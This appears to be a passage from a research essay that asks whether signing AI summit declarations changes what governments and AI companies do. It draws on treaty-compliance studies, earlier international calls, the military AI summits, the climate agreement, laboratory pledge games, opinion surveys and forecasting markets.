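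The report was easier to deliver than the thresholds. It had a chair, Yoshua Bengio, and its writers could describe what scientists knew and disagreed about without getting governments to accept a limit. It also needed only support from a few governments and experts willing to write it, so the other signatories didn't have to do anything.

The series continued after the quarrel in Paris. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out a year later, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It cites METR's and SaferAI's work on company frameworks, so governments and researchers can use it to monitor those frameworks, which are also a product of the summits. But it is hard to credit the report to the signatures. Britain could have commissioned it without a declaration, although a text endorsed by the United States and China probably made it easier to recruit experts from many countries.

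### Whether the refusers left the testing network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has a clearer link to a summit text. At its launch in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, the network said it was building on the statement of intent that leaders had issued in Seoul six months earlier (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Eight of the ten countries behind that statement joined, along with the EU. Germany and Italy didn't join separately, while Kenya joined without having signed the leaders' statement.

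However, several members had announced their institutes before the Seoul summit, so their signatures partly recorded what they were already doing.

The network also allows a direct test of whether refusing to sign in Paris meant withdrawing from cooperation. Eight of its ten members signed the Paris statement; the United States and Britain did not. If refusal meant withdrawal, those two should have left the network or at least become less active in it.

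Neither Britain nor the United States left the network. When it met in San Diego in December 2025, ten months after Paris, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* listed the same ten members. Britain had also taken on a larger role as the network's coordinator. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AISI after a meeting in Seoul that July, still listed both countries.

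By then the network had finished its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers, among other things, how to make two institutes' results comparable and how to draw out a model's full abilities so that a test doesn't underestimate them. The members designed it to complement existing guidance, most notably a document from NIST, the American standards agency. American technical work was therefore still shaping the common method, although a list of members doesn't show how many people the United States sends or how much it spends.

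The two governments had good reason to stay in the network, because both gain from compatible testing methods and membership doesn't oblige anyone to restrict a company. Their membership is good evidence that a refusal to sign can leave technical cooperation intact, but it doesn't show whether they would accept binding rules. A government could also stay in the network and decline to back other summit products, such as the scientific report.

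At the San Diego meeting, members confirmed that the group would be renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name. The British government attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development.

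The new name suited an American administration whose vice-president had told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. It also suited Britain, which had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name. Neither government has publicly linked the new name to the refusals. If the refusals did contribute to the change, they affected how the members described their work more than who took part.

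### Laws that arrived at the same time

From mid-2025, new laws make it harder to tell what the Seoul signatures achieved. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice under which developers of the most capable general-purpose models write safety frameworks with measurable tiers of risk. Developers that don't sign it must show another way of meeting their obligations under the AI Act.

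California passed a law that September requiring large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. It took effect on 1 January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, which takes effect in 2027 and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. All five had signed in Seoul, but the laws would have required them to have frameworks anyway.

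The months between the Seoul summit and March 2025 are the most useful period for studying the effect of the signatures, because the European code and the American state laws came later. Even then, companies knew that the EU was preparing rules and could have started writing their safety policies early for that reason.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the companies' frameworks also informed the laws in the EU, California and New York. If so, some signatures mattered more for giving legislators a working example to copy than for changing what the signatories did. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written such frameworks before anyone signed in Seoul, so legislators might have had an example without the summit.

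## What treaties and earlier declarations show

The record since Seoul doesn't show whether signing changed what AI companies did or whether the companies that signed would mostly have written a safety framework anyway. Political scientists have debated the same question about treaties since the 1990s, with much more data.

### Why good compliance can mislead

In the early 1990s, a group of scholars reported that states usually keep the treaties they sign, although hardly anyone punishes them for breaking one. The scholars blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administrations or sudden economic change, and thought that advice and money would do more good than sanctions.

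Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the record of compliance with treaties but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether a 75% cut in rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She hears as few mistakes at their concerts as at concerts in a district that made no cuts, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

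To allow for this, Downs and colleagues proposed looking at a treaty's "depth of cooperation", or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each is tempted to cheat, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the agreed cut gets larger. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect an agreement to cut tariffs by 5%, but even permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37%.

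Their historical cases mostly fit this pattern. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required both countries to reduce their launchers but allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Under the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, most of the reductions came before ratification. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its members often broke it. The United States, for example, converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000.

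The START treaty is harder to explain because it cut American and Soviet warheads by about 40% without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet political system had since collapsed, so its earlier arms programme was a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. This is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in their measure. Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so a sceptic can make almost any treaty look shallow by assuming that its members were about to change course anyway.

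Under almost any assumption, AI summit declarations require little beyond what signatories would do anyway, so even perfect compliance with the New Delhi text would not show whether it had any influence. The promise companies made at Seoul to publish safety frameworks required more, and eight of the 20 signatories did not keep it.

### The dispute over IMF commitments

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied a voluntary promise by members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts Article VIII of the fund's rules agrees not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, for example by stopping an importer from buying the dollars he needs to pay a foreign supplier. Acceptance is permanent, but the IMF offers no direct reward for it and rarely punishes a breach.

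Simmons argued that investors do most of the enforcing. Article VIII sets a clear standard, and regular consultations with IMF staff make breaches visible. The promise therefore ties a government's hands, in Fearon's terms, because breaking it damages the government's reputation.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) reused Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. The simplest comparison suggests that accepting Article VIII had a very large effect. Countries that had accepted it restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% (1,326 of 1,746) for the others. After allowing for measurable differences between the countries, Simmons had estimated that acceptance reduced the chance of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points.

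Von Stein thought this was still too high because of when countries changed their policies. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. The IMF usually encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before signing, so countries had often already reformed by the time they signed.

Some reasons for both reforming and signing are also hard to measure, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets. To estimate their influence, von Stein used one equation to predict which countries would sign and two to predict restrictions, one for signatories and one for other countries. She found that countries were less likely to restrict payments if they were more likely to sign than their measurable characteristics suggested. In her model, this pattern reflects unmeasured motives rather than the treaty. She estimated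 that signing itself reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

She thought investors could still learn something from a government signing Article VIII, because qualifying took effort and that kept out governments that had no intention of complying. The effort worked like the burden in Martin's model of joining institutions, and AI declarations impose no such burden.

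Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government may sign because it intends to comply, and its signature may later keep it from breaking its word in a crisis. They also argued that some of the earlier reforms could be an effect of the treaty, if governments were preparing for the scrutiny that would follow. Von Stein had considered this and pointed out that countries were more likely to impose restrictions after the year they signed than during it, which is not what one would expect from governments protecting a new reputation.

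Simmons and Hopkins also criticised her statistics. One of her variables marked the years after a country had signed, so it predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes estimates from this type of model unreliable. When they removed the correction for hidden motives from her model, the estimated effect rose only from 13 to 16 points. Most of the gap between 13 and 27 came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction.

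They then tried matching each country that signed with a case in which a country had not signed. The two had to have the same number of years of restrictions over the previous four years and similar income, trade and political institutions. They found a match for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

| Comparison | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
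|---|---|
| Signatories and non-signatories, with no adjustment | 50 percentage points |
| Simmons, adjusting for measurable differences | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein, also adjusting for hidden motives | 13 points in the first year after lifting restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matching similar countries | 18 points in the year of signing and 24 in the next |

The matched estimate is imprecise: the 95% confidence interval for the year after signing runs from 4 points to 43, and the one for the year of signing just includes zero. Simmons and Hopkins also acknowledge that matching can't adjust for unmeasured motives. But the lowest estimates for the first year are not trivial. One year after its last restriction, a country had a 24% chance of imposing new ones if it had not signed and an 11% chance if it had. So at least half of the original 50-point gap probably reflects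 differences between the countries that signed and those that didn't, but signing itself seems to have had some effect.

It would be unwise to expect a similar effect from an AI declaration. The IMF publishes information on each member's restrictions, but breaches of a vaguely worded declaration are much harder to spot. The matching method also requires many comparable countries, and the United States and China, whose decisions matter most for frontier AI, have no match.

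Signing seems slightly more likely to have influenced the companies that made the Seoul commitments than the IMF countries, because most of the companies' safety frameworks came after the first signatures, whereas many of the countries had reformed before signing.

The IMF research also gives some support to the idea of participation thresholds. Simmons found that governments were more likely to accept Article VIII, and to comply with it, if others in their region did. But she attributed this to competition for investment. A country with restrictions looks worse to investors if its neighbours have none, and a breach attracts less notice if the neighbours are breaking the rule too. The same effect may not apply to AI declarations, because few investors are likely to avoid a country for not endorsing one.

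### The cyberspace call of 2018

President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018, eight years before the similarly named call on AI safety. It sets out nine voluntary principles, including protecting elections from hackers and stopping private companies from hacking their attackers in return. Just over 50 states supported it at first, including Britain, Canada, Japan and all the members of the EU. The United States, China and Russia did not. Microsoft, Google and Facebook signed even though the US government had refused.

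Most governments that wanted to join did not wait for the United States. About 80 states had joined by November 2021, when Vice-President Kamala Harris announced in Paris that the United States would support the call as well. Some of the later signatories may have been waiting for something else, such as approval at home, but roughly 30 of them joined while the leading cyber power was still outside. China and Russia did not join after the United States did.

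The United States joined ten months after Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump. The principles had not changed, so the new administration explains the decision better than pressure from the growing list of signatories does. Joining also made little practical difference, because the United States had been working on rules for cyberspace all along. In 2019 it issued a statement on responsible state behaviour with more than two dozen partners. In the first half of 2021 it accepted two United Nations reports on the subject, as did China and Russia.

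All three major countries missing from the 2018 list later negotiated about cyberspace, so their absence did not predict a refusal to negotiate. AI is similar in that a few states have most of the capability, and a long list of signatories can grow without them. But a state can accept a principle against attacking hospitals and still keep its hackers, so the cyber case offers little guidance on whether governments would accept limits on the technology itself.

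### The Christchurch Call

In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Two months later Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and President Macron issued the Christchurch Call, which asked governments and internet companies to stop terrorists from using online platforms in this way. Seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight companies backed it at its launch.

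In 2019 the White House supported the aims of the Christchurch Call, a pledge to curb terrorist content online, but declined to join, citing freedom of expression. Another 31 countries joined that September, bringing the total to 48. The United States joined in May 2021 under the Biden administration, which restated the earlier objection as a reservation, saying it would do nothing to violate the free speech protections in the US constitution.

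The most important practical work did not depend on the American government. In 2019 the large platforms agreed to turn their joint forum on terrorist content into an independent organisation and drew up procedures for responding when an attacker broadcasts a killing. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Amazon had supported the call from the beginning, and they controlled most of the services it covered.

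In 2022, after becoming a member of the call, the United States joined New Zealand, Twitter and Microsoft in a research project on how recommendation algorithms affect what people see. A government outside the call could have paid for similar research, but membership gave American officials a reason to meet the people planning the project.

The Christchurch Call resembles frontier AI more closely than the cyberspace call does, because a few companies, most of them American, hold the relevant capability. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris Call of November 2026, though the US government did not. A government's refusal to sign need not stop companies from making promises or keeping them. But the Christchurch Call asked for something fairly easy. A platform loses little by removing a video of a massacre, and its competitors gain nothing by leaving the video up. An AI company that delays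 a powerful model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

### The military AI summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started in 2023, are a better test of what happens when a major power leaves. The United States endorsed the first two of the summits' three non-binding texts but declined to endorse the third.

| Summit | Text | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
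|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |
| Nairobi, April 2027 (planned) | None yet | – | – | – |

The figures for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, a 2026 commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The total rose in Seoul, so China's refusal to sign there evidently did not lead many others to refuse. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, put both totals at about sixty, in which case China's refusal would still have had no visible effect.

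In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed the declaration when the meeting closed on 5 February 2026 (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The total had reached 40 three weeks later, when RSIS published its commentary. An undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. Late endorsements therefore made up some of the drop from Seoul, but the list was still at least a quarter shorter.

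Several delegates and other attendees told Waldersee that some countries hesitated to sign because of tension between the United States and Europe and uncertainty about their future relations. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that a government unsure of its standing with Washington will find it hard to endorse principles that Washington might oppose. This is better evidence of contagion than a shorter list of signatories alone, because it comes partly from people who were there. But the attendees described a general worry about the alliance, which might have made those governments hesitate even if the United States had not revealed its decision until the last day.

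The text had also become more demanding. Its 20 principles include clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight, "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS adds that the organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025 and lost momentum when it was delayed. But the text still left out three of the five main recommendations from the series' own expert commission, including a binding agreement to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control.

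The Spanish list includes many American allies but not the United States. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea all endorsed the text, as did 24 of the 32 members of NATO. The NATO members that did not endorse it include Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which border Russia and rely heavily on American protection. They may not have wanted to annoy Washington. They may also have been unwilling to limit their own forces while Russia developed military AI quickly, a problem that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described as a "prisoner's dilemma". Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, endorsed the text.

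The two major powers that stayed out, the United States and China, behaved very differently at the United Nations. The United States had already voted against a resolution calling for informal talks on military AI, and the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that it did not attend the talks in Geneva in June 2026. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that the United States had also suspended work on its own declaration on military AI, although many like-minded states supported it. China voted for the resolution, took part in the talks and favoured a new UN process. Russia, which the REAIM organisers had never invited, voted against the resolution but brought a working paper to Geneva.

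The refusal in A Coruña was therefore a fair guide to what the United States would do next on military AI. It was a poor guide to what China would do, and to how the United States would act at other AI summits, since the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration 16 days later.

RSIS doubted in February that there would be a fourth summit, but Kenya announced in June that it would host one. Horowitz and Kahn had urged middle powers to continue without worrying much about whether the Americans and Chinese took part. This approach makes sense if the aim is to help ordinary armies test and use AI safely, but it won't limit the American and Chinese armed forces, which have the most advanced systems.

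The United States and China may prefer to settle such matters with each other. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The A Coruña text affirms a similar principle, human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. If Bessent's account is right, neither government was rejecting that principle when it refused to sign in February.

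### American withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement

Withdrawing from a treaty gives other governments more time to react than refusing to sign a declaration on the day of a summit. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's rules delayed the exit until November 2020. The United States rejoined in February 2021 under President Biden. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

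No other country left the Paris Agreement during the first American withdrawal. Nicaragua and Syria, the only two countries that had not signed, joined within six months of Trump's announcement. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro talked about leaving during his 2018 election campaign but stayed in once he was president. During the second withdrawal, Argentina's government considered leaving, and an Indonesian climate envoy asked publicly why his country should comply if the United States did not. Both countries were still members when the American exit took effect in January 2026.

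Türkiye came closest to following the United States. It had signed the Paris Agreement but not ratified it, and in July 2017 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said the American decision made ratification less likely. His parliament approved the agreement in October 2021, eight months after the United States returned. The timing suggests that Türkiye was waiting for the United States, but the new climate loans it had secured by then may have mattered more. Erdoğan's main complaint had been that Türkiye would not get money promised to developing countries.

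Staying in the agreement is also easy. Each country sets its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it, so a government that had lost confidence in the others could remain a member and do less. In 2018, for instance, Australia said it would stop paying into the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, after Trump had stopped American payments. Other donors largely filled the gap, pledging about $9.8 billion the following year. It is much harder to tell whether governments also weakened their own climate policies because of the American exit. Experiments on climate pledges can test that reaction more directly.

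The climate record gives a summit host some reason to expect that other states will stay if the United States leaves an AI declaration, but much less reason to expect that binding limits on AI would survive an American exit. The United States produces about 13% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, so other countries can still achieve a good deal without it, and every tonne they avoid helps. Limits on training the most capable AI models would work differently because most of the leading developers are in the United States or China. If either country left, the other would have to decide whether to keep restraining its own companies while its main rival went ahead.

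## What experiments, surveys and forecasts show

In laboratory games, researchers can record what each player promises, what she expects of the others and how much money she then gives up. Records of treaties and summits rarely show what governments expected of one another.

### A game with pledges and real money

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game that tested a process like the one in the Paris climate agreement. They played in 39 groups of five. Each student got five black poker chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red ones worth €1 each, and could keep them or give them to the group. Every chip given paid 5 cents to each member. If the group gave 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell by two percentage points with each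 further chip, reaching zero at 100. The instructions didn't mention climate change.

Above the 50-chip mark, giving a red chip cost a student €1 and brought her 45 cents on average (5 cents plus 2% of €20), while the group gained €2.25. Each student therefore did best by keeping her red chips, although all five earned €24 each if they gave everything and only €14.50 each if they gave nothing.

Before giving any chips, each student proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each student then pledged a number of chips. The students knew that neither the target nor the pledges were binding. They gave their chips in two rounds and saw the results of the first before the second. They also guessed how many chips the others would give on average, and earned €1 for a good guess.

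Ten groups played only this game. In the other 29, the members also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two rounds of giving or at the end. The grades didn't affect anyone's earnings, so in theory, as Barrett (2015) pointed out in a lecture, such a review shouldn't change behaviour.

The reviews raised targets and pledges more than contributions. Students proposed an average target of about 79 chips without a review and about 92 with one, whether it came straight after the pledges or at the end. Contributions rose noticeably only when the review came at the end. They were 19% higher, which cut the average chance of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%. This result is uncertain, because an increase that large would appear by chance about 11% of the time if the review had no effect. With or without a review, groups on average pledged less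 than their target and gave less than they had pledged.

When the other four members of a group each pledged five more chips, a student expected about two and a half more from each of them and gave about two more herself. When people gave a lot, pledges and expectations were almost always high, but some people gave little even when both were high. All 39 groups made pledges, so the experiment can't show what effect pledging itself had.

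Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first round as a free rider. Only one of the 11 most successful groups had a free rider. The six least successful groups, which gave too little to have a chance of avoiding the loss, averaged 1.7 free riders. Students who had been willing to give also cut back in the second round after seeing others give little. This resembles one government's refusal to sign spreading to others, except that the students were reacting to a failure to pay, not to a refusal to pledge.

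The students also graded one another. Midway through the game, a member's grade depended on her first contribution, not her pledge. At the end, members who had pledged more got worse grades for the same contribution. Watchdog groups similarly grade AI companies on their safety frameworks. If they are harshest on companies that promised a lot, a cautious company may promise less next time.

Laboratory results on pledge and review are mixed. In *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found that pledge and review failed to improve cooperation, though it could act as a safeguard. They also found that groups that began with an easier form of cooperation did not trust each other more afterwards. This counts against the hope that governments will build trust by signing an undemanding AI declaration first, although a short game leaves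 out the years of meetings that might follow a real declaration.

### Whether voters follow other countries

Most people say their country should act on climate change whatever others do. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) analysed two polls covering 26 countries. In the poll of Americans and Europeans, 79% wanted their country to do as much as possible even if others did less, and 21% wanted it to do only as much as others. In the other, a World Bank poll of 16 countries, just 8% said their country should act only if other countries reached an agreement.

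Tingley and Tomz also surveyed 708 American adults, recruited online and more liberal than the general population. Respondents chose what the United States should do if most other countries increased their use of fossil fuels, cut it or kept it the same. The researchers scored the answers from −100 for a large American increase to 100 for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries kept their use the same, 64 if they cut it a little and above 70 if they cut it a lot. The average did not fall if other countries increased their use.

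If people felt the same way about AI, governments that signed a declaration could win some support abroad for similar action, and governments that refused would do little harm to that support. But the survey respondents had no money at stake, while the students who cut back after seeing free riders were protecting their own money. Voters may also be less generous about AI if they fear a rival's progress threatens their security.

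*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger) reports three experiments in ten countries with high carbon emissions. A government's climate pledge raised public support in other countries for ambitious climate policies only if the pledge was unconditional. AI companies that offer to pause only if all their main rivals do the same may therefore do little to raise public support abroad for a pause.

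### What a promise does to opinion at home

A government's own promise had a larger effect on its voters. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) asked 2,230 American adults to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris climate agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut emissions by 25%, or had refused to join. Respondents then compared three policies: a 25% cut that would cost the average household $32 a month, a 10% cut that would cost $10, and no new laws.

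| Choice | Support without a pledge | Support with a 25% pledge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% cut instead of no new laws | 64% | 78% | 14 points |
| 25% cut instead of 10% cut | 36% | 65% | 29 points |
| 10% cut instead of no new laws | 74% | 75% | 1 point |

The pledge affected supporters of both main parties. Among Republicans, it raised the share who preferred a 25% cut to no new laws from 46% to 66%. In a second survey of 1,574 people, its effect on that choice was 14 or 15 percentage points whether the cut cost $16 or $128 a month.

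These figures probably overstate a pledge's effect in practice, because people in the survey's pledge group got a clearer reminder than voters usually get of which policies would honour the promise and which would break it.

A third survey, of 1,248 people, tested pledges of 10% and 30%. With a 10% pledge, only 28% preferred the 25% cut to the 10% cut, fewer than the 36% who did so with no pledge. The 10% pledge seems to have made the 10% cut look good enough. With a 30% pledge, which neither policy would meet, 57% preferred the 25% cut, fewer than with a 25% pledge. A weak AI declaration could similarly make weak rules easier to defend. But the New Delhi text has no measurable target, so voters would struggle to use it as a standard.

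When a government breaks a promise, foreign criticism can add to the political damage at home. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, told 2,884 American adults that the United States had pledged a 25% cut and had then achieved either the full cut, a 5% cut or no cut. Half the respondents also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed.

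| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |

Without criticism, a government that kept its promise in full gained only nine points over one that cut emissions by 5%. If foreign governments criticised only those that fell short, the gain was about 30 points. Criticism of a 5% cut did 22 points of damage, but this fell to eight if the government apologised and promised to do more. Defiance did little to help.

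Everyone in this survey read that the United States had made a pledge, so the results can't separate the effect of breaking a promise from the effect of doing too little. Part of the 2013 survey of 708 Americans comes closer to separating them. Half the respondents read that a foreign country had said it would use less fossil fuel, and half that it had signed a treaty promising to do so. In both versions, it then used much more. The treaty raised support for cutting off trade with the country from 37% to 51%, and for criticising it publicly from 48% to 59%. An AI summit declaration is closer to the spoken promise than to the treaty, so breaking one would probably provoke a milder reaction than breaking a treaty.

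### From students and voters to governments

The students in Magdeburg all had the same number of chips and could see what everyone gave, but in frontier AI, two countries have most of the leading developers and can hide much of what those developers do. Barrett and Dannenberg warned that cooperation generally gets harder in groups larger than five, and that climate pledges are hard to compare because countries express them so differently. Governments also have advantages the students lacked, since they can negotiate for months, offer each other money and meet again the next year.

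Voters influence governments only if they know what has happened. Tingley and Tomz acknowledged that their surveys on shaming show how people would react if they heard foreign criticism, and many people don't follow the news closely enough to hear it. Few voters are likely to know whether their country endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The surveys are therefore most relevant to prominent refusals, such as those in Paris in 2025, and to promises that campaigners can quote.

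Evidence from people who attend climate negotiations is more directly relevant. UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* describes a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientific experts who had registered for the UN's annual climate conferences. Of those surveyed, 77% supported publicly comparing countries' efforts, and 57% expected this to have a substantial effect. The respondents know how governments work, but they were giving opinions, and having spent years on the process may make them more inclined to believe in it.

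A better test would use officials who work on AI as its subjects, just as a study of military signals used members of Israel's parliament. Each official could see one of two lists of signatories, identical except that one includes the United States. They would then estimate how many countries will join a scheme for testing AI models, guess what officials elsewhere would estimate, and say whether their own government should join. If the two groups differed in their guesses about other officials' estimates, that would show a change in second-order expectations. If they also differed on whether their government should join, that would suggest the change affected their policy advice.

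### Forecasts of an agreement between the United States and China

On the forecasting site Metaculus, users estimate the probability of an event and the site combines their estimates. On Polymarket, another forecasting site, users trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so a price of 38 cents implies a chance of about 38%.

Two Metaculus questions about treaties that would control or monitor AI development cover the period before and after the Paris summit of February 2025. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* concerns whether the United States and China will both sign such a treaty, and *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* concerns whether both will be parties to one, which normally also requires ratification. The latest figures in the table come from *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus collection that includes both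 questions.

| Event | Before the Paris summit | July 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sign before 2030 | 35% | – | 26% |
| Both sign before 2035 | 59% | – | 40% |
| Both sign before 2040 | 71% | – | 50% |
| Both are parties before 2030 | 20% | 19% | 16% |
| Both are parties before 2035 | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Both are parties before 2040 | 37% | 40% | – |

The signing estimates were made in January 2025 and had barely changed since December. By October they had fallen sharply. Some decline was expected because less time remained. If a treaty were equally likely to be signed at any time, the 35% chance of signing before 2030 would have fallen to about 31% by October. By the same calculation, the 59% chance of signing before 2035 would have fallen only to 56%, but the actual estimate was 40%, so forecasters had become more pessimistic.

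The refusals in Paris are one possible reason for the lower estimates for signing. But the estimates for becoming parties were almost the same in July 2025, five months after the summit, as in October 2024. If the American refusal had seriously discouraged forecasters, those estimates should have dropped too. A new administration and a trade dispute could also explain the lower estimates for signing. Each question had fewer than 30 forecasters, so a few people changing their minds could also have lowered them.

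The latest figures in both series predate the New Delhi summit, so they can't show whether the American return in February 2026 had any effect. Other questions have only one reading each. Mantic's *AI singularity props* reports that in March 2026 a play-money market on Manifold gave a 6% chance that the two countries would sign an agreement before 2027 restricting frontier AI research. In June, Metaculus gave a 9% chance that they would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development.

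A Polymarket contract covered something closer to what the United States and China later did. It would pay out if the Trump administration announced a channel with China on AI safety by 22 May 2026, around the time of a Trump–Xi summit. But Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel* shows only seven traders and $72 of trades, with the price of a "yes" falling from 65 to 38 cents in about three hours. BetaPoly's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) reports that most of the early money bet on the summit went on tariffs. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September, four months after the contract closed. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

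None of these questions is about who will sign a summit declaration. One Manifold market, on whether there would be an international AI treaty in 2026, explicitly excludes the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, as Mantic shows, because it requires a legally binding text with at least three signatories. The agreement founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization might meet that test without limiting anyone's AI, so even an accurate forecast about treaties could be weak evidence of whether countries will restrain AI.

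Researchers could collect better data around the Geneva summit of June 2027. Months beforehand, a forecasting site could open separate questions on whether each of 30 or 40 governments will endorse the declaration and whether each will join a specific testing scheme by 2029. The site would need a few hundred forecasters and a daily record of their estimates. If the United States announced a refusal before other governments had decided, researchers could see whether the estimated chances of those governments endorsing the declaration fell within days, and whether the estimates for the testing scheme also fell.

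Conditional questions would help too. On Metaculus, 11 forecasters once put the chance of a US–China AI treaty at 1% if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. A similar pair of questions could cover a testing scheme with and without an American signature in Geneva. The gap between the two answers could overstate the signature's influence, because forecasters might treat a refusal as a sign of bad relations that would hurt the scheme anyway.

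Such figures would be more trustworthy if they came from experienced forecasters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project in which professional forecasters from Metaculus estimate whether confidence-building measures between the United States and China over AI and nuclear weapons would succeed. But even very good forecasters can report only their own expectations, so finding out what governments expect requires asking officials.

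### How a forecast could lower participation

Suppose ten governments are considering a testing scheme. Three will join whatever happens, three will never join, and four will join only if they expect at least six others to. If a respected institute forecasts that seven will join, each of the four expects six partners and joins, so seven governments join. If the institute forecasts three, the four stay out and only three join.

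Both forecasts come true, so the institute's accuracy record can't show whether the institute predicted the result or caused it. A government that distrusts the forecast might still decline to sign if it thinks other governments believe the forecast. A widely reported forecast could therefore do more damage than a confidential one with the same number.

For this to happen, governments have to see the forecast, and enough of them have to be waiting to see whether others sign. A Metaculus question with 20 forecasters is unlikely to reach a cabinet. A figure that newspapers repeat or the host announces has a better chance. A low forecast could also raise participation by alarming the host into phoning undecided governments.

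Low participation after a low forecast would not prove that the forecast caused it, since forecasters and governments read the same news. A randomized experiment would give the clearest evidence. Two panels of forecasters will often give different numbers for the same scheme, so researchers could show one panel's number to a randomly chosen half of a group of officials and the other panel's number to the rest, then compare how many in each half would advise joining.

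A forecasting group could test whether low forecasts reduce participation in real international declarations. It would estimate participation in several dozen of them, publish a random half of the estimates before the meetings and keep the rest sealed until afterwards. If low forecasts do reduce participation, it would fall further below what earlier meetings suggested when the group published a low estimate than when it kept one sealed. The drop should also come mainly from governments that had said they were waiting for others.
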